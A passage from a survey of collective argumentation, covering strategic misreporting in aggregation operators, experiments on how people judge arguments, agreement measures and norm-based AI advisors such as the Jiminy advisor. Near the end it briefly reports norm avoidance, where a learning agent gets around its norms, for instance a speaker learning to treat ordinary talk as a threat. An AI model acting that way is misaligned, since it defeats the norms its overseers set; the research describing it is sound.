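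The credulous and super-credulous operators are Pareto optimal under set-based preferences but not under counting-based ones. Extending the earlier case, in which one detective accuses the cook and the other accuses the gardener, shows why. The accident argument still attacks the proposal to charge somebody, and that proposal now attacks a proposal to close the file. A new pathologist's report that the wound could not have been accidental attacks the accident argument. The report and the claim that it is unreliable attack each other, and both detectives are undecided about them.

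| | Cook | Gardener | Accident | Charge | Close file | Report | Unreliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detective 1 | in | out | out | in | out | undecided | undecided |
| Detective 2 | out | in | out | in | out | undecided | undecided |
| Both credulous operators | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Alternative | undecided | undecided | out | in | out | in | out |

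The operators' result differs from each detective's labelling on five arguments. The alternative, which relies on the pathologist, differs from each on only four and contradicts neither detective. Awad and colleagues' own counterexample has the same totals. Under set-based preferences the alternative is no improvement, because it accepts or rejects the report, which both detectives left undecided.

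### Lies that help and lies that harm

Without the pathologist, if both detectives are honest, the sceptical operator leaves all five remaining arguments undecided, and Detective 1 disagrees with the group on every one. If Detective 1 pretends to suspect the gardener, the two submissions are identical and the group adopts them. Detective 1 then disagrees only about the cook and the gardener. This is a gain under set-based and counting preferences, and also if clashes between in and out count double, since total disagreement then falls from 5 to 4.

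Detective 2 gains even more, because the group now agrees with Detective 2 about everything. Awad and colleagues call such a lie *benevolent* because it helps the liar and at least one other member and harms no member. They prove that every profitable lie under the sceptical operator is benevolent.

Whatever the liar submits, the group accepts an argument only if all the other members accept it, and rejects one only if they all reject it. If the lie leads the group to decide an argument it would have left undecided, the result therefore moves closer to all the other members, but only sometimes closer to the liar. If the lie instead leaves undecided an argument the group would have decided, the result moves away from every member by the same amount, because they had all agreed on that argument. So if the lie brings the overall result closer to the liar's view, it brings it closer to each other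 member's view by at least as much.

The lie leads to the verdict that the gardener did it, which both detectives prefer. This does not conflict with Pareto optimality, because Detective 1 does not believe the gardener did it, so that verdict was not among the alternatives considered. Detective 1 gets a verdict closer to their own judgment but can no longer defend it honestly. The lie is also benevolent only towards the group's members, who do not include the gardener.

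The sceptical operator is strategy-proof only when members have set-based preferences that place "undecided" between "in" and "out". When everyone reports honestly, the result never directly contradicts any member's view. A lie could bring the result closer to the liar's own view only by making it contradict that view on some argument, and under these preferences agreement on other arguments cannot make up for a contradiction.

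Under the credulous operator, a member's lie can harm other members. Suppose Detective 1 accuses the cook and Detective 2 cannot choose between the two suspects. Nobody defends the cook, so the group accepts the accusation. Detective 2 would prefer to leave the question open and can do so by pretending to suspect the gardener. The group is then undecided about both suspects, which leaves Detective 1 worse off. The operator treats "undecided" as consent, so a member who wants a question left open has to pretend to hold the opposite view.

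| Members' preferences | Sceptical: Pareto optimal? | Sceptical: profitable lies | Both credulous operators: Pareto optimal? | Both credulous operators: profitable lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set-based | yes | benevolent | yes | can harm others |
| Counting | yes | benevolent | no | can harm others |
| Set-based, undecided in the middle | yes | none | yes | can harm others |
| Counting, undecided in the middle | yes | benevolent | no | can harm others |

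These theorems assume that all members label the same graph, but one can check directly that nobody in the three-member example can gain by lying. Any two members agree on just one argument, which they both accept and the third rejects. If the third member lies, the sceptical first pass could settle only that argument, and would settle it against the liar's view.

### Misreporting a value ranking

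Members who submit rankings may care more about a single decision than about their distance from the group's labelling. In Lisowski's model of such members, one argument is decisive, and each member wants the group to accept it exactly when it is accepted under their own ranking.

The decisive argument on the diesel panel is the ban, which Expert 2 supports but the panel rejects under the Borda rule. Expert 2's honest ranking is economy > environment > fairness > infrastructure. Suppose Expert 2 instead reports environment > economy > infrastructure > fairness.

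| | Economy | Fairness | Environment | Infrastructure | Ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 2 honest | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | out |
| Expert 2 lies | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | in |

The environment now outranks fairness, so the artisans' complaint no longer defeats the ban. The panel's ranking now matches Expert 2's honest ranking, and the panel adopts all of Expert 2's verdicts. Expert 1, who opposes the ban, could not undo this even after noticing it. To put fairness back above the environment, Expert 1 would have to rank fairness first and the environment last. Fairness would then also outrank the economy, so the subsidies would survive the objection that there is no money and would answer the artisans' complaint.

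A majority vote on attacks is open to a different lie. Expert 2 cannot change the majority for the artisans' complaint against the ban, but can withdraw support for the attack on the subsidies by reporting fairness > economy > environment > infrastructure. The subsidies are then in, the complaint is out, and the panel accepts the ban. Expert 2 gains from this lie if they care about the decision, but loses if they want the fewest disagreements with their own labelling. The honest result differed from that labelling only on the ban, whereas the new one differs on both the complaint and the subsidies.

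Similarly, in the three-member example, the group accepts a and c and rejects b if a Borda tie goes to x. Member 2, who ranks y > x > z, can report y > z > x instead. Then z gets 4 points, y 3 and x 2, so the group accepts b and c. Member 2 gains if b is the decisive argument, but still disagrees with the group about two arguments.

No reasonable voting rule avoids the problem altogether. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, any strategy-proof rule for three or more options that always picks one winner and lets every option win on some profile is a dictatorship. Lisowski extends this result to arguments by showing that whenever a member can lie to get a preferred value to the top of the group's ranking, the same lie changes a verdict in some framework.

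The framework has one argument for each value. Let w be the value that comes first when everyone is honest. The argument for w attacks the argument for the liar's favourite value, and the arguments for all the values that the liar prefers to w attack the argument for w. With w on top, the attacks on its argument fail, so the favourite's argument is out. The lie puts a value that the liar prefers to w on top. If that value is the favourite, the attack from w's argument fails. Otherwise, the argument for the new top value defeats w's argument. Either way, the favourite's argument is in.

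Lisowski considers a rule that lets one member choose the top value and orders the rest by Borda. Nobody can gain by lying about which value comes first, but a verdict can depend on two values lower down, so members can sometimes still gain by lying about those. Merging graphs does not avoid the problem either. Lisowski shows that, among rules that always turn graphs fitting strict rankings into another such graph, a rule is manipulable exactly when some ranking rule that reproduces its results is manipulable.

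Lisowski suggests two kinds of protection. One is to make a successful lie hard to find. Under some voting rules, such as the single transferable vote, determining whether such a lie exists is NP-hard, and Lisowski proves that this difficulty carries over to arguments. This difficulty would not protect the diesel panel, whose members can easily try every ranking of four values.

The other protection comes from the framework. If every possible ranking gives the decisive argument the same label, no report can change that label. This protects the question of whether Hal was justified in taking Carla's insulin, but not the question of whether he owes her compensation.

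### Which verdicts people find appropriate

In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) studied which properties of an aggregation rule people care about, a question that theorems cannot answer. They recruited 400 US residents online in 2015 and paid them $0.25 each.

Every participant read six short stories about a committee of ten. In one, a virologist warns of a flu pandemic, and the government must decide whether to stock up on medicine. Journalists say the virologist has a financial interest in the manufacturers, while the virologist's employer denies it. Six committee members believe the employer and four believe the journalists. Participants had to say whether the committee should buy the medicine, as plurality voting implies, or declare itself undecided, as the sceptical and credulous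 operators imply. An undecided committee would postpone the decision for further investigation.

The experiment varied three things:

- *The margin.* For half the participants, all the votes were six to four, and for the rest nine to one.
- *Personal harm.* Three of each participant's stories had a conclusion that would harm an individual, such as a ban for a football player, and three did not.
- *Accountability.* One group read only the story, and another also read a reminder of the consequences. A third learned that every committee member would have to defend the decision, and a fourth that all of them would share responsibility for a mistake.

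Overall, 64% of answers followed plurality. Participants significantly preferred it in 11 of the 16 combinations of conditions and never significantly preferred the undecided verdict. Support for plurality was 59% when the decision would harm somebody and 68% when it would not. For narrow votes, it was 58%. The paper reports 64% for nine-to-one votes, but that is the overall average, so with two groups of similar size the figure must be about 70%. The paper's statistical analysis also implies a gap of this size between narrow and nine-to-one votes.

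When the vote was close and someone could be harmed, participants were roughly evenly split. The formal models of these rules had left out both the margin of the vote and the possible harm. A group could account for both by using an interval method that requires a clear margin, and a larger margin for conclusions that would harm someone.

Accountability made no significant difference, though it was the main reason Caminada and Pigozzi gave for their operators. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may weigh two costs. Let Dₒ be the burden of defending a decision one opposed, and Dᵤ the burden of defending indecision when one had a view. If m of N members are in the minority, plurality imposes a total burden of mDₒ and indecision a total of NDᵤ. Plurality is therefore better when

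Dᵤ > (m/N) Dₒ.

In a six-to-four vote, this holds if defending indecision is more than 40% as unpleasant as defending the opposite of one's view.

The null result is weaker evidence about real committees, because the participants were onlookers who would not have to defend anything. They learned from a single sentence that other people would have to. The study had enough statistical power to rule out all but a small effect of that sentence, but sitting on the committee might have a larger effect.

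The design also leaves several rules untested. Participants saw votes on the supporting arguments but not on the conclusion, so voting on the premises and deducing the rest would also give the answer "buy the medicine". No participant judged a case like that of the three directors, where plurality rejects a conclusion and every objection to it. Awad and colleagues therefore present their findings as evidence about principles, not complete rules. Some participants may simply have disliked postponing the decision.

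### Whether people's verdicts follow their values

All methods that start from rankings or defeat graphs rely on Bench-Capon's account of how a ranking leads to a verdict. Bodanza and Freidin (2023), in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, tested this account in four experiments with students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, who had no background in logic or argumentation theory.

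The first experiment, with 64 students, used the insulin case with Hal renamed Martina. Of the students, 94% linked the argument about Carla's property to property alone, and 72% linked the argument from necessity to life alone. Bench-Capon assigns the compensation argument to property, but only one student did so. Of the rest, 38% linked it to life, 31% to both values and 30% to neither. Only 1% accepted the argument that a poor person need not replace the insulin, although Bench-Capon's model accepts it for anyone who puts life first.

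The second experiment, with 62 students, suggests why. The students were invited to add missing arguments, and 19 wrote comments. Eleven of these opposed the poverty argument or supported replacing the insulin. One student pointed out that Carla might need the insulin to survive too. People may therefore judge a larger framework than the one they are given, and a group that derives verdicts from rankings would miss this.

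Bodanza and Freidin used each student's answers about values and defeats to predict which arguments that student would accept. They compared Bench-Capon's model with two others. One ignores values. Under the other, which ignores attacks, people accept the arguments for their preferred value.

| Correct predictions | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values and attacks (Bench-Capon) | 69.6% | 69.4% | 49.1% |
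| Attacks only | 66.4% | 68.5% | 44.6% |
| Values only | 71.9% | 62.9% | 59.8% |

The three models performed almost equally in the first experiment. In the second, the values-only model did worse, perhaps because students rated each value on a ten-point scale instead of comparing the two directly. Bodanza and Freidin note that preferences inferred from separate ratings can be the reverse of those people express in a direct comparison. A group that collects value rankings should therefore probably ask for comparisons.

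The third experiment, with 56 students, is the most informative because it has only two arguments. Argument A is that a defendant should be convicted because the evidence shows guilt. Argument B is that the evidence was obtained illegally and so cannot be used. B attacks A, and nothing attacks B, so every audience should accept B. Someone who ranks evidence above legality should accept both. Of the students, 45% accepted only A, 27% only B and 14% both.

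Bodanza and Freidin looked more closely at the students who linked A to evidence and B to legality and did not rank legality higher. Of the nine who ranked evidence higher, eight accepted only A and one accepted both. Among those who ranked the values equally and chose one argument, nine chose A and five chose B, although B's attack on A should succeed for all of them. So when an attack failed, most of these students rejected the weaker argument, as if the attack had been reversed, rather than treating the two arguments as compatible.

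In the three-member example, reversing failed attacks leaves each member with only the argument for their top value, so a vote on arguments would reject each of a, b and c by two to one instead of accepting all three. Nine students are too few to settle how real members would behave, and some may have seen a two-way conflict from the start. But a group that derives its members' verdicts from their rankings could easily check those verdicts with the members first.

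In the fourth experiment, 74 students received two cases with the same structure. Illegally obtained evidence pointed to guilt in one case and to innocence in the other. The model predicts that each student accepts two arguments, and no student's answers matched its predictions exactly. However, the reported percentages add up to about 100, so students apparently picked one argument each, and the mismatch is weak evidence against the model.

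About a fifth of the students changed the relative importance they gave to evidence and legality from one case to the other, which is more relevant to aggregation. The changes tended to favour whichever value helped the accused. Only 15 people made them, and the differences in which arguments students accepted were not statistically significant, so the evidence for a bias towards leniency is weak. Still, a group has reason to ask its members for their rankings again before using them in a new decision.

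## Measuring agreement and keeping several positions

A group can record only what its members agree on, measure how far apart their judgments are, or publish several positions side by side, instead of merging them into one verdict.

### What every member accepts

The simplest way to avoid overruling anyone is to accept an argument only if every member accepts it under their own ranking. This is the rule the sceptical first pass uses to accept arguments, without the repair that follows.

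As in the first pass, the two-member diesel panel keeps the ban and two other arguments, and the original panel keeps no arguments. The three-member group also keeps none, because member 3 rejects a, member 1 rejects b and member 2 rejects c.

Agreement among the actual members is easier to reach than Bench-Capon's objective acceptance, which requires every possible audience to accept an argument. Kim and colleagues give an example with six arguments about a city development, where a and b concern sustainability, c and d economics, and e and f traffic. Argument a attacks d and e, b attacks a, c attacks d, d attacks b, and f attacks c. Every possible audience accepts e and f. Argument e survives the attack from a because only an audience that ranks traffic first and sustainability last accepts a, and for that audience the attack fails. Two members who both put sustainability first, but disagree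 about the other two values, would also both accept b.

Kim and colleagues also prove that objective acceptance stays hard to check even when no value has more than two arguments.

In *Collective Satisfaction Semantics for Opinion Based Argumentation*, Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) consider unanimity improbable in public debates. When the members are not unanimous on any argument, the resulting empty set does not show how far apart they are.

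### Degrees of agreement

Kampik and Nieves (2025), in *Disagree and Commit*, measure partial agreement instead. Their title is a management slogan for people who still differ but agree enough to act. The group first chooses a *topic* T, the set of arguments it wants to agree on. If a member accepts the set E, that member's *degree of satisfaction* with a proposed set S is

h(E, S, T) = (|T ∩ E ∩ S| + |T \ (E ∪ S)|) / |T|.

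Agreement between two sets is the share of topic arguments that both include or both leave out. If a member has several acceptable sets, the closest one counts.

The group then looks for the proposal that maximizes the satisfaction of its least satisfied member, or the mean or median satisfaction of all members. The highest values that any proposal achieves are the degrees of *minimum*, *mean* and *median agreement*, respectively.

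In their value-based example, a and b attack each other, c attacks b, and d attacks c. The topic consists of all four arguments, each with its own value. Each member compares only two values and keeps every attack that this comparison does not block.

| Member | Prefers | Accepts | Satisfaction with {a, d} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a's value to b's | a, d | 1 |
| 2 | b's value to a's | b, d | 1/2 |
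| 3 | c's value to d's | a, c, d | 3/4 |

The degrees of minimum, mean and median agreement are 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4, and the proposal {a, d} achieves all three. Members 2 and 3 disagree about three arguments, so any proposal differs from one of them on at least two, and its minimum agreement cannot exceed 1/2.

Kampik and Nieves also measure how much a single value contributes to disagreement. They delete every preference that involves the value, recompute the degree of agreement, and subtract the new degree from the old. Without preferences about b's value, members 1 and 2 keep all the attacks, and each can accept either {a, d} or {b, d}. Minimum agreement rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so the value's impact on it is −1/4. The impact on mean agreement is −1/6, and on median agreement −1/4.

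Part of this effect arises because the measure counts undecided members as fully satisfied with either outcome. Members 1 and 2 have lost the preference that settled the matter for them, without coming to share a view. A large negative impact therefore shows that a value divides the members, but not that discussing it would lead them to agree.

### The best compromise in the three-member example

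Kampik and Nieves's formula applies directly to the three-member example, though they do not consider it themselves. The members accept {a, c}, {a, b} and {b, c}. The proposal {a, b, c} matches each of them on two of the three arguments, so each member's satisfaction is 2/3. Every other proposal has a lower minimum and a lower average satisfaction, and none has a higher median.

This is the set that no value ranking supports, but the definition allows it because any subset of the topic counts as a proposal. Plurality voting gave the same result. When each member has one accepted set, mean satisfaction is the average, over the arguments, of the share of members who agree with the proposal. The best proposal therefore follows the majority on each argument, so the measure has the same incoherence as voting on arguments one at a time.

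Whether this is a defect depends on what the group does with the number. Kampik and Nieves mainly want to assess how far diverging judgments are aligned, not to find a joint judgment. An impossible midpoint is harmless for that purpose, because it correctly shows that all three members are one argument away from the same set. But they also suggest using degrees of agreement to decide whether to deliberate further or commit, and no coherent set of priorities would let this group commit to a, b and c.

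If the group considers only sets that some ranking supports, its options are the three members' own verdicts. Each verdict satisfies one member completely and the other two to degree 1/3. Minimum and median agreement fall from 2/3 to 1/3, and mean agreement falls to 5/9. The lower figures are the ones to use before committing to a decision.

The level of agreement also depends on the measure and the topic. On the original diesel panel, with all seven arguments as the topic, minimum agreement is 3/7, mean agreement 2/3 and median agreement 6/7. Expert 2's verdict achieves that median but matches Expert 3's on only one argument, so the median alone can give a misleading impression of near-consensus. If the topic is the ban alone, the minimum is 0 and the median is 1.

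### When new arguments arrive

A group that commits based on partial agreement has reason to ask whether the agreement will last. Kampik and Nieves study debates in which people add arguments without changing the attacks between existing ones. If every member accepts the whole topic, the topic stays the same, and no new argument attacks anything a member accepts, then all three degrees of agreement stay at 1, because the arguments each member accepted still counter every attack on them.

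Kampik and Nieves state that, without these conditions, minimum agreement cannot fall below ⌊|T′|/2⌋ / |T′|, where T′ is the topic after the additions and the brackets mean rounding down. In their proof, they consider two members who disagree about everything and a proposal that matches each member's position on about half the topic. The bound is correct for two or three members but can fail for four.

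Suppose four members all accept a and b, which nothing attacks. Someone then adds c, which attacks a, and d, which attacks b, and all four arguments have different values. Both attacks succeed for the first member, neither succeeds for the second, only the attack on b succeeds for the third, and only the attack on a succeeds for the fourth. Of a and b, the members now accept neither, both, only a, and only b, respectively. Whatever position the group proposes on a and b, one member holds the exact opposite view, so minimum agreement has dropped from 1 to 0, although the stated bound is 1/2.

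Kampik and Nieves also give a tighter bound for members who continue to agree on part of the topic, but their formula can give a negative value for the maximum fall in agreement. The idea behind it is sound for two or three members. If they all still accept s of the topic arguments, they can disagree only about the rest, so minimum agreement can fall by at most ⌈(|T′| − s)/2⌉ / |T′|.

In tests on randomly generated debates with three members, median agreement was the most stable and minimum agreement the least. Adding new arguments to the topic made agreement less stable, but the number added had no clear effect. The average impact of a single value was typically at most 10% of the largest possible impact, and never above 20%. Each value in these debates belonged to only one argument, so a value that belonged to many arguments could matter more.

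### Choosing only coherent positions

Rossie and colleagues rule out proposals like {a, b, c} by choosing only among extensions of the shared framework. Participants vote for or against each argument, or abstain. For each participant, the rule scores an extension by how many of their votes it matches, how many it clashes with, or the first number minus the second. It then picks the extension with the best total across participants, or the one best for the worst-off participant.

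In one of their examples, six people vote on five arguments. Five vote for a and four for e, but no argument has everyone's support, so the unanimous set is empty. The rule instead picks {a, e}, which has 11 more matches than clashes in total.

Because these rules require coherence, they can reject an argument that everyone supports. Every extension excludes an argument if its attacker is itself unattacked, even when nobody voted on the attacker. Rossie and colleagues also forbid participants to vote for both an attacker and its target, so they would not accept member 1's verdict of a and c as a vote.

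A vote in this model expresses a belief that an argument is true. In *Truth-Tracking Evaluation in Opinion-Based Argumentation*, Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues later defined what it means for such methods to track the truth. This test suits factual disputes better than disputes over values.

### Representing voters by several positions

*Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues, 2024) keeps several coherent positions instead of one. Its method is intended for platforms such as Polis, where citizens post comments and approve other people's. Participants rarely read every comment, so their approvals may be incomplete or contradictory. The method takes the preferred extensions of the shared framework as the possible positions and selects at most k of them to represent the voters.

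If voter i approves the set A(i), a position π represents that voter to degree

repᵢ(π) = |π ∩ A(i)| / |A(i)|.

When the group selects several positions, only the one that represents the voter best counts.

Their main example comes from a Polis discussion of electoral reform in Canada. It has eight arguments, and Bernreiter and colleagues added the attacks by hand:

- f₁ and f₂ favour the first-past-the-post system. Proportional representation causes deadlock (f₁), and first-past-the-post is more stable (f₂).
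- p₁, p₂ and p₃ favour proportional representation. Seats should reflect votes (p₁), and proportional representation promotes cooperation (p₂) and prevents wild policy swings (p₃).
- s₁ and s₂ favour one alternative system, the single transferable vote, and m₁ favours another, mixed-member proportional representation.

The framework has eight preferred extensions, which come from three independent choices: either p₁ and p₂ or f₁; either p₃ or f₂; and either s₁ and s₂ or m₁. Someone who approves f₂, p₁ and p₂ has an agreement score of 2/3 with the position {p₁, p₂, p₃, m₁} and 1 with {f₂, p₁, p₂, m₁}.

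Seven voters approved f₂ and all three arguments for proportional representation. No position contains both f₂ and p₃, so none can represent these voters fully. *Core-representation* allows for this by dividing the number of a voter's approved arguments in a position by the largest number that any one position contains. That maximum is three for these voters, so a position with three of their four arguments scores 3/4 on the first measure and 1 on core-representation. Selecting one suitable position per voter always gives everyone full core-representation, but that would be too many positions to summarise a large discussion.

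With k fixed, the *utilitarian* rule maximises average representation, and the *egalitarian* rule maximises that of the worst-represented voter. The *harmonic* rule lies between them, giving weight 1 to the worst-represented voter, 1/2 to the next, 1/3 to the one after, and so on. *Maximum coverage* maximises the number of fully represented voters. For two positions, the Canadian data give these results:

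| Rules | Selected positions | Average | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian, maximum coverage | {p₁, p₂, p₃, s₁, s₂} and {f₂, p₁, p₂, m₁} | 0.938 | 0 |
| Egalitarian, harmonic | {p₁, p₂, p₃, s₁, s₂} and {f₁, f₂, m₁} | 0.936 | 0.5 |

Three people approved only f₁, and the first selection does not represent them at all. The second does, and the average hardly changes.

### Which groups deserve a position

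Aziz, Brill and colleagues proposed a fairness condition for elected committees in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014). If a large enough group of voters all approve the same candidate, the committee must include a candidate whom at least one of them approves.

Bernreiter and colleagues adapt this to positions. With n voters and k positions, their two conditions apply to any group of at least n/k voters whom one position could fully represent. *Strong justified representation* requires one selected position to fully represent everyone in the group. *Justified representation* requires only that some selected position fully represent at least one member of the group.

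The strong condition is sometimes impossible to meet. Suppose there are four voters, the positions are {a, c}, {a, d} and {a, e}, and k is 2. The first voter approves only a, so all three positions suit that voter. Each of the other three voters fits a different position. The first voter then forms a large enough group with each of the others, and two positions cannot serve all three groups.

Maximum coverage always meets the weaker condition. Suppose it left a group of at least n/k voters with no fully represented member, although one position would fully represent them all. Assign each fully represented voter to one selected position that fully represents them. There are fewer than n such voters, so at least one of the k positions has fewer than n/k of them. Replacing that position with the group's would lose fewer than n/k voters and gain at least n/k, so the original selection did not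 have maximum coverage.

The other three rules can fail justified representation. In a four-voter example with k = 2, two voters hold exactly the same position, but these rules choose two other positions that represent each of them to degree 3/4. Choosing the shared position instead would leave one of the remaining voters represented only to degree 1/4. Justified representation ignores partial representation, so violating it here is not obviously unfair.

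### Computing the selection

Deciding whether k positions can fully represent every voter is NP-complete, even with one voter, because it is already hard to tell whether an approved argument belongs to any preferred extension. The same question about core-representation is complete for Θ₂P, even with two voters. Θ₂P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time with the answers to a number of NP questions that grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. Checking core-representation requires finding each voter's best attainable score before checking whether the selection achieves it.

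Small debates are manageable because a program can list all the positions. For larger ones, Bernreiter and colleagues suggest a greedy method. At each step, it adds the position that most improves the selection. In their timing test, the exact utilitarian rule finished only one of 30 debates with 23 to 27 positions within 45 seconds. The greedy version finished all 30, in 0.06 seconds on average. In a separate simulation, its average score was never below 99% of the exact rule's.

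They recommend maximum coverage when justified representation is essential. Otherwise, they recommend the utilitarian or harmonic rule, which did better overall in simulations. The simulated voters were noisy copies of positions in the framework, so the method probably worked better on them than it would on real ballots.

### When the group still has to act

The shared framework contains no values, which matters when the voters are audiences. In the three-member example, the only preferred extension of the cycle is the empty set, which represents every member to degree 0. Its core-representation is 1 for every member, because core-representation is defined as 1 when no position contains anything the voter approves.

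The method does better on the original diesel panel, whose shared framework has two preferred extensions: Expert 1's verdict {B, D, F} and Expert 3's verdict {A, C, E, G}. Selecting both represents those two experts fully and Expert 2 to degree 3/4.

A group could instead choose among the positions that some value ranking supports, but approvals alone would mislead it. Expert 2's position {A, B, D, F} contains everything Expert 1 accepts, so when only approvals count, it and Expert 3's position fully represent all three experts. Yet both positions accept the ban, which Expert 1 opposes. Rossie and colleagues similarly object that leaving an argument off an approval ballot can mean either rejection or abstention. Counting votes against arguments, or using Kampik and Nieves's similarity formula, would take Expert 1's opposition into account.

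Several positions can guide a single action if they all favour it. For example, the two-member diesel panel can publish both members' reasons and still ban diesel cars. When the positions disagree about the action, the group has to set k to 1. The threshold n/k is then the whole group, so justified representation protects nobody, including minorities, unless one position already suits everyone. On the original diesel panel's shared framework, the utilitarian rule then picks {B, D, F}, with an average representation of 7/12 against 5/12 for {A, C, E, G}. That position rejects the ban, although two of the three experts support it.

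## An artificial agent acting for people with different values

A smart speaker or a self-driving car often has to act for several people who want different things. Its designers could use one of the methods already described, by having the device apply the Borda rule to its users' value rankings, act only on what the sceptical operator accepts, or ask a person whenever the degree of agreement is low. But these methods start from a finished list of arguments, and a device has to work out which arguments apply to its current situation. Researchers who design such agents therefore tend to use *structured argumentation*, in which a program builds the arguments from facts and rules.

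### The Jiminy advisor

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose a component that advises a device on ethically sensitive decisions. It is named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience. Stakeholders such as the users, the manufacturer and the legal system supply *norms* in advance, because nobody can consult them about every decision. Most norms state what ought to happen if certain facts hold. Others classify facts or permit exceptions. The advisor chains facts and norms into arguments, and arguments with incompatible conclusions attack each other.

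The paper's example is a smart speaker that records conversations and picks up signs of a grave danger to society. The stakeholders supply these norms:

- The law: a manufacturer's device should comply with the law, and a company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.
- The household: a device that collects data should protect its users' privacy, and a device that finds a threat should report it.
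- The manufacturer: a device that finds a threat should collect data without the users' permission, and a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

Liao and colleagues stipulate which conclusions conflict. Protecting privacy and obeying the law attack each other, and collecting data without permission conflicts mutually with both privacy and the GDPR. Protecting privacy also attacks reporting the threat, and collecting data attacks obeying the law, but these two attacks go only one way.

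The advisor has up to four stages and can stop once the obligations it has accepted no longer conflict.

| Stage | What the advisor combines | What the speaker should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | nothing; each stakeholder stands alone | obey the law (law); protect privacy (household); collect data (manufacturer) |
| 2 | all the stakeholders' arguments | collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy |
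| 3 | all the stakeholders' norms | obey the law, report and comply with the GDPR; or collect data and report; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| 4 | norms plus priorities between stakeholders | obey the law, report and comply with the GDPR |

At the first stage, the household's privacy argument defeats the household's argument for reporting, and the three stakeholders want three incompatible things. The second stage puts all the arguments into one graph, which has two preferred extensions. The argument for obeying the law is in neither. The argument for reporting is in one, because the manufacturer's argument for collecting data defeats the privacy argument that had defeated it.

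The third stage lets an argument use norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm classifies the company as doing business in Norway, and the law requires such companies to comply with the GDPR. Combining these norms gives an argument that neither stakeholder could build alone. This argument counters the one for collecting data, which makes obeying the law acceptable again, but there are now three options instead of two.

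Pooling norms works better in a variant of the example, where the law permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. Permissions override obligations in this system. The new argument defeats both the household's privacy argument and the manufacturer's argument for collecting data, so the only remaining advice is to obey the law and report the threat.

The fourth stage adds norms that rank the stakeholders in particular situations. If the device collects data, the law has priority over the manufacturer. If there is a critical danger, the law has priority over the household; otherwise, the household has priority. In the original example, the law comes first and only one option remains. If the speaker had found no threat, the same norms would have led it to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR.

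On its own, the household would have protected its privacy and not reported the threat. The final advice is the opposite on both points, and the household itself supplied the argument for reporting. The example is a little artificial because it treats obeying the law as incompatible with protecting privacy, even though the GDPR is a privacy law. But the same kind of reversal can happen whenever one stakeholder's argument removes an objection that another stakeholder found decisive.

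Liao and colleagues reject both majority rule and a fixed order of stakeholders. They require the facts that trigger a priority to be established before the advisor considers anyone's obligations, so a stakeholder cannot put itself first merely by making a disputed claim. But they take the priority norms themselves as given, which gives a great deal of power to whoever writes them.

In the three-member example, suppose members 1, 2 and 3 supply arguments a, b and c respectively, each for their own top value. The combined graph is the familiar cycle, whose only preferred extension is empty. Liao and colleagues suggest breaking such cycles with priorities. If member 1 comes first, a defeats b, and c's failed attack on a is reversed, so a attacks c. Only a is then accepted. Under any strict order, the first member's argument wins and the other two lose. The first member is therefore a dictator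 in that situation, although a different member may come first in another.

The number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially from one stage to the next. A self-driving car might therefore work through the stages until it runs out of time, then use the best advice it has found. In sensitive applications, the stakeholders might prefer to stop at the earliest stage without a conflict, so that the priorities are used only when nothing else resolves the conflict.

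The paper supports the design with proofs and worked examples, not trials. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, builds on it with agents that learn by trial and error while an argument-based advisor judges whether they have broken a norm. Alcaraz evaluated the components separately, including the supervised agents in simulated taxi environments. The thesis also describes *norm avoidance*, in which an agent learns to get around the norms, for example by creating a situation where a norm no longer applies. The smart speaker could do this too, because the household outranks the law only while there is no threat. If the speaker gained from reporting people, it might learn to interpret ordinary conversation as a threat.

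### Accepting only what everyone accepts

The 2023 Jiminy advisor doesn't represent values. *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, 2024) uses them to decide which arguments each member is willing to make. ASPIC+ is a widely used system of structured argumentation. For each value, a member gives every statement a weight and sets a minimum. If a statement's weight is below the minimum for any value, the member drops the statement and argues from its negation instead. A member who is indifferent keeps the statement.

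Suppose weights run from 0 to 3 and there are two values. One member has limits of 2 and 1 and gives a statement weights of 3 and 2, so the statement passes for that member. Another member has limits of 1 and 3 and gives the same statement weights of 2 and 2. The statement passes on the first value but fails on the second, so this member rejects it.

A filter lets someone refuse an argument outright, which a ranking of values does not. Wallner and colleagues give the example of an argument that we should kill half of humanity to avoid overpopulation. A person can accept its factual premises and still regard it as illegitimate. The members' limits and weights also stay private, since the others see only the arguments that come out of the filter.

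Each member then has their own framework, and the group accepts the arguments that belong to every member's grounded extension. The accepted arguments never conflict, because any two that did would also conflict in each member's framework, and a grounded extension cannot contain a conflict. But the group may be unable to defend what it accepts. In one example, both members accept d, although c counts against it. The first member rejects c because of a, and the second rejects it because of b. The first member's values exclude b and the second's exclude a, so the group accepts d but neither a nor b, and has no answer to c.

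Each member of the group has a reason, but they have no reason in common, as happens when the two-member diesel panel approves the ban. Separate reasons may be enough in a household, but a public authority would probably need to give everyone the same explanation.

The more serious difficulty is that every member has a veto. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) describes a self-driving car that must either run over a pedestrian or turn and get scratched. The pedestrian has a very strong reason for turning, and the car's owner has a weak reason against it. If each accepts only the option that suits them, the intersection of their views contains neither option, even though the car should obviously turn.

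### Comparing the strongest objections

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues base their alternative on the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In this theory, an action is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and only on grounds that anyone in the same position could raise. They cannot appeal to overall welfare or combine their objections with other people's.

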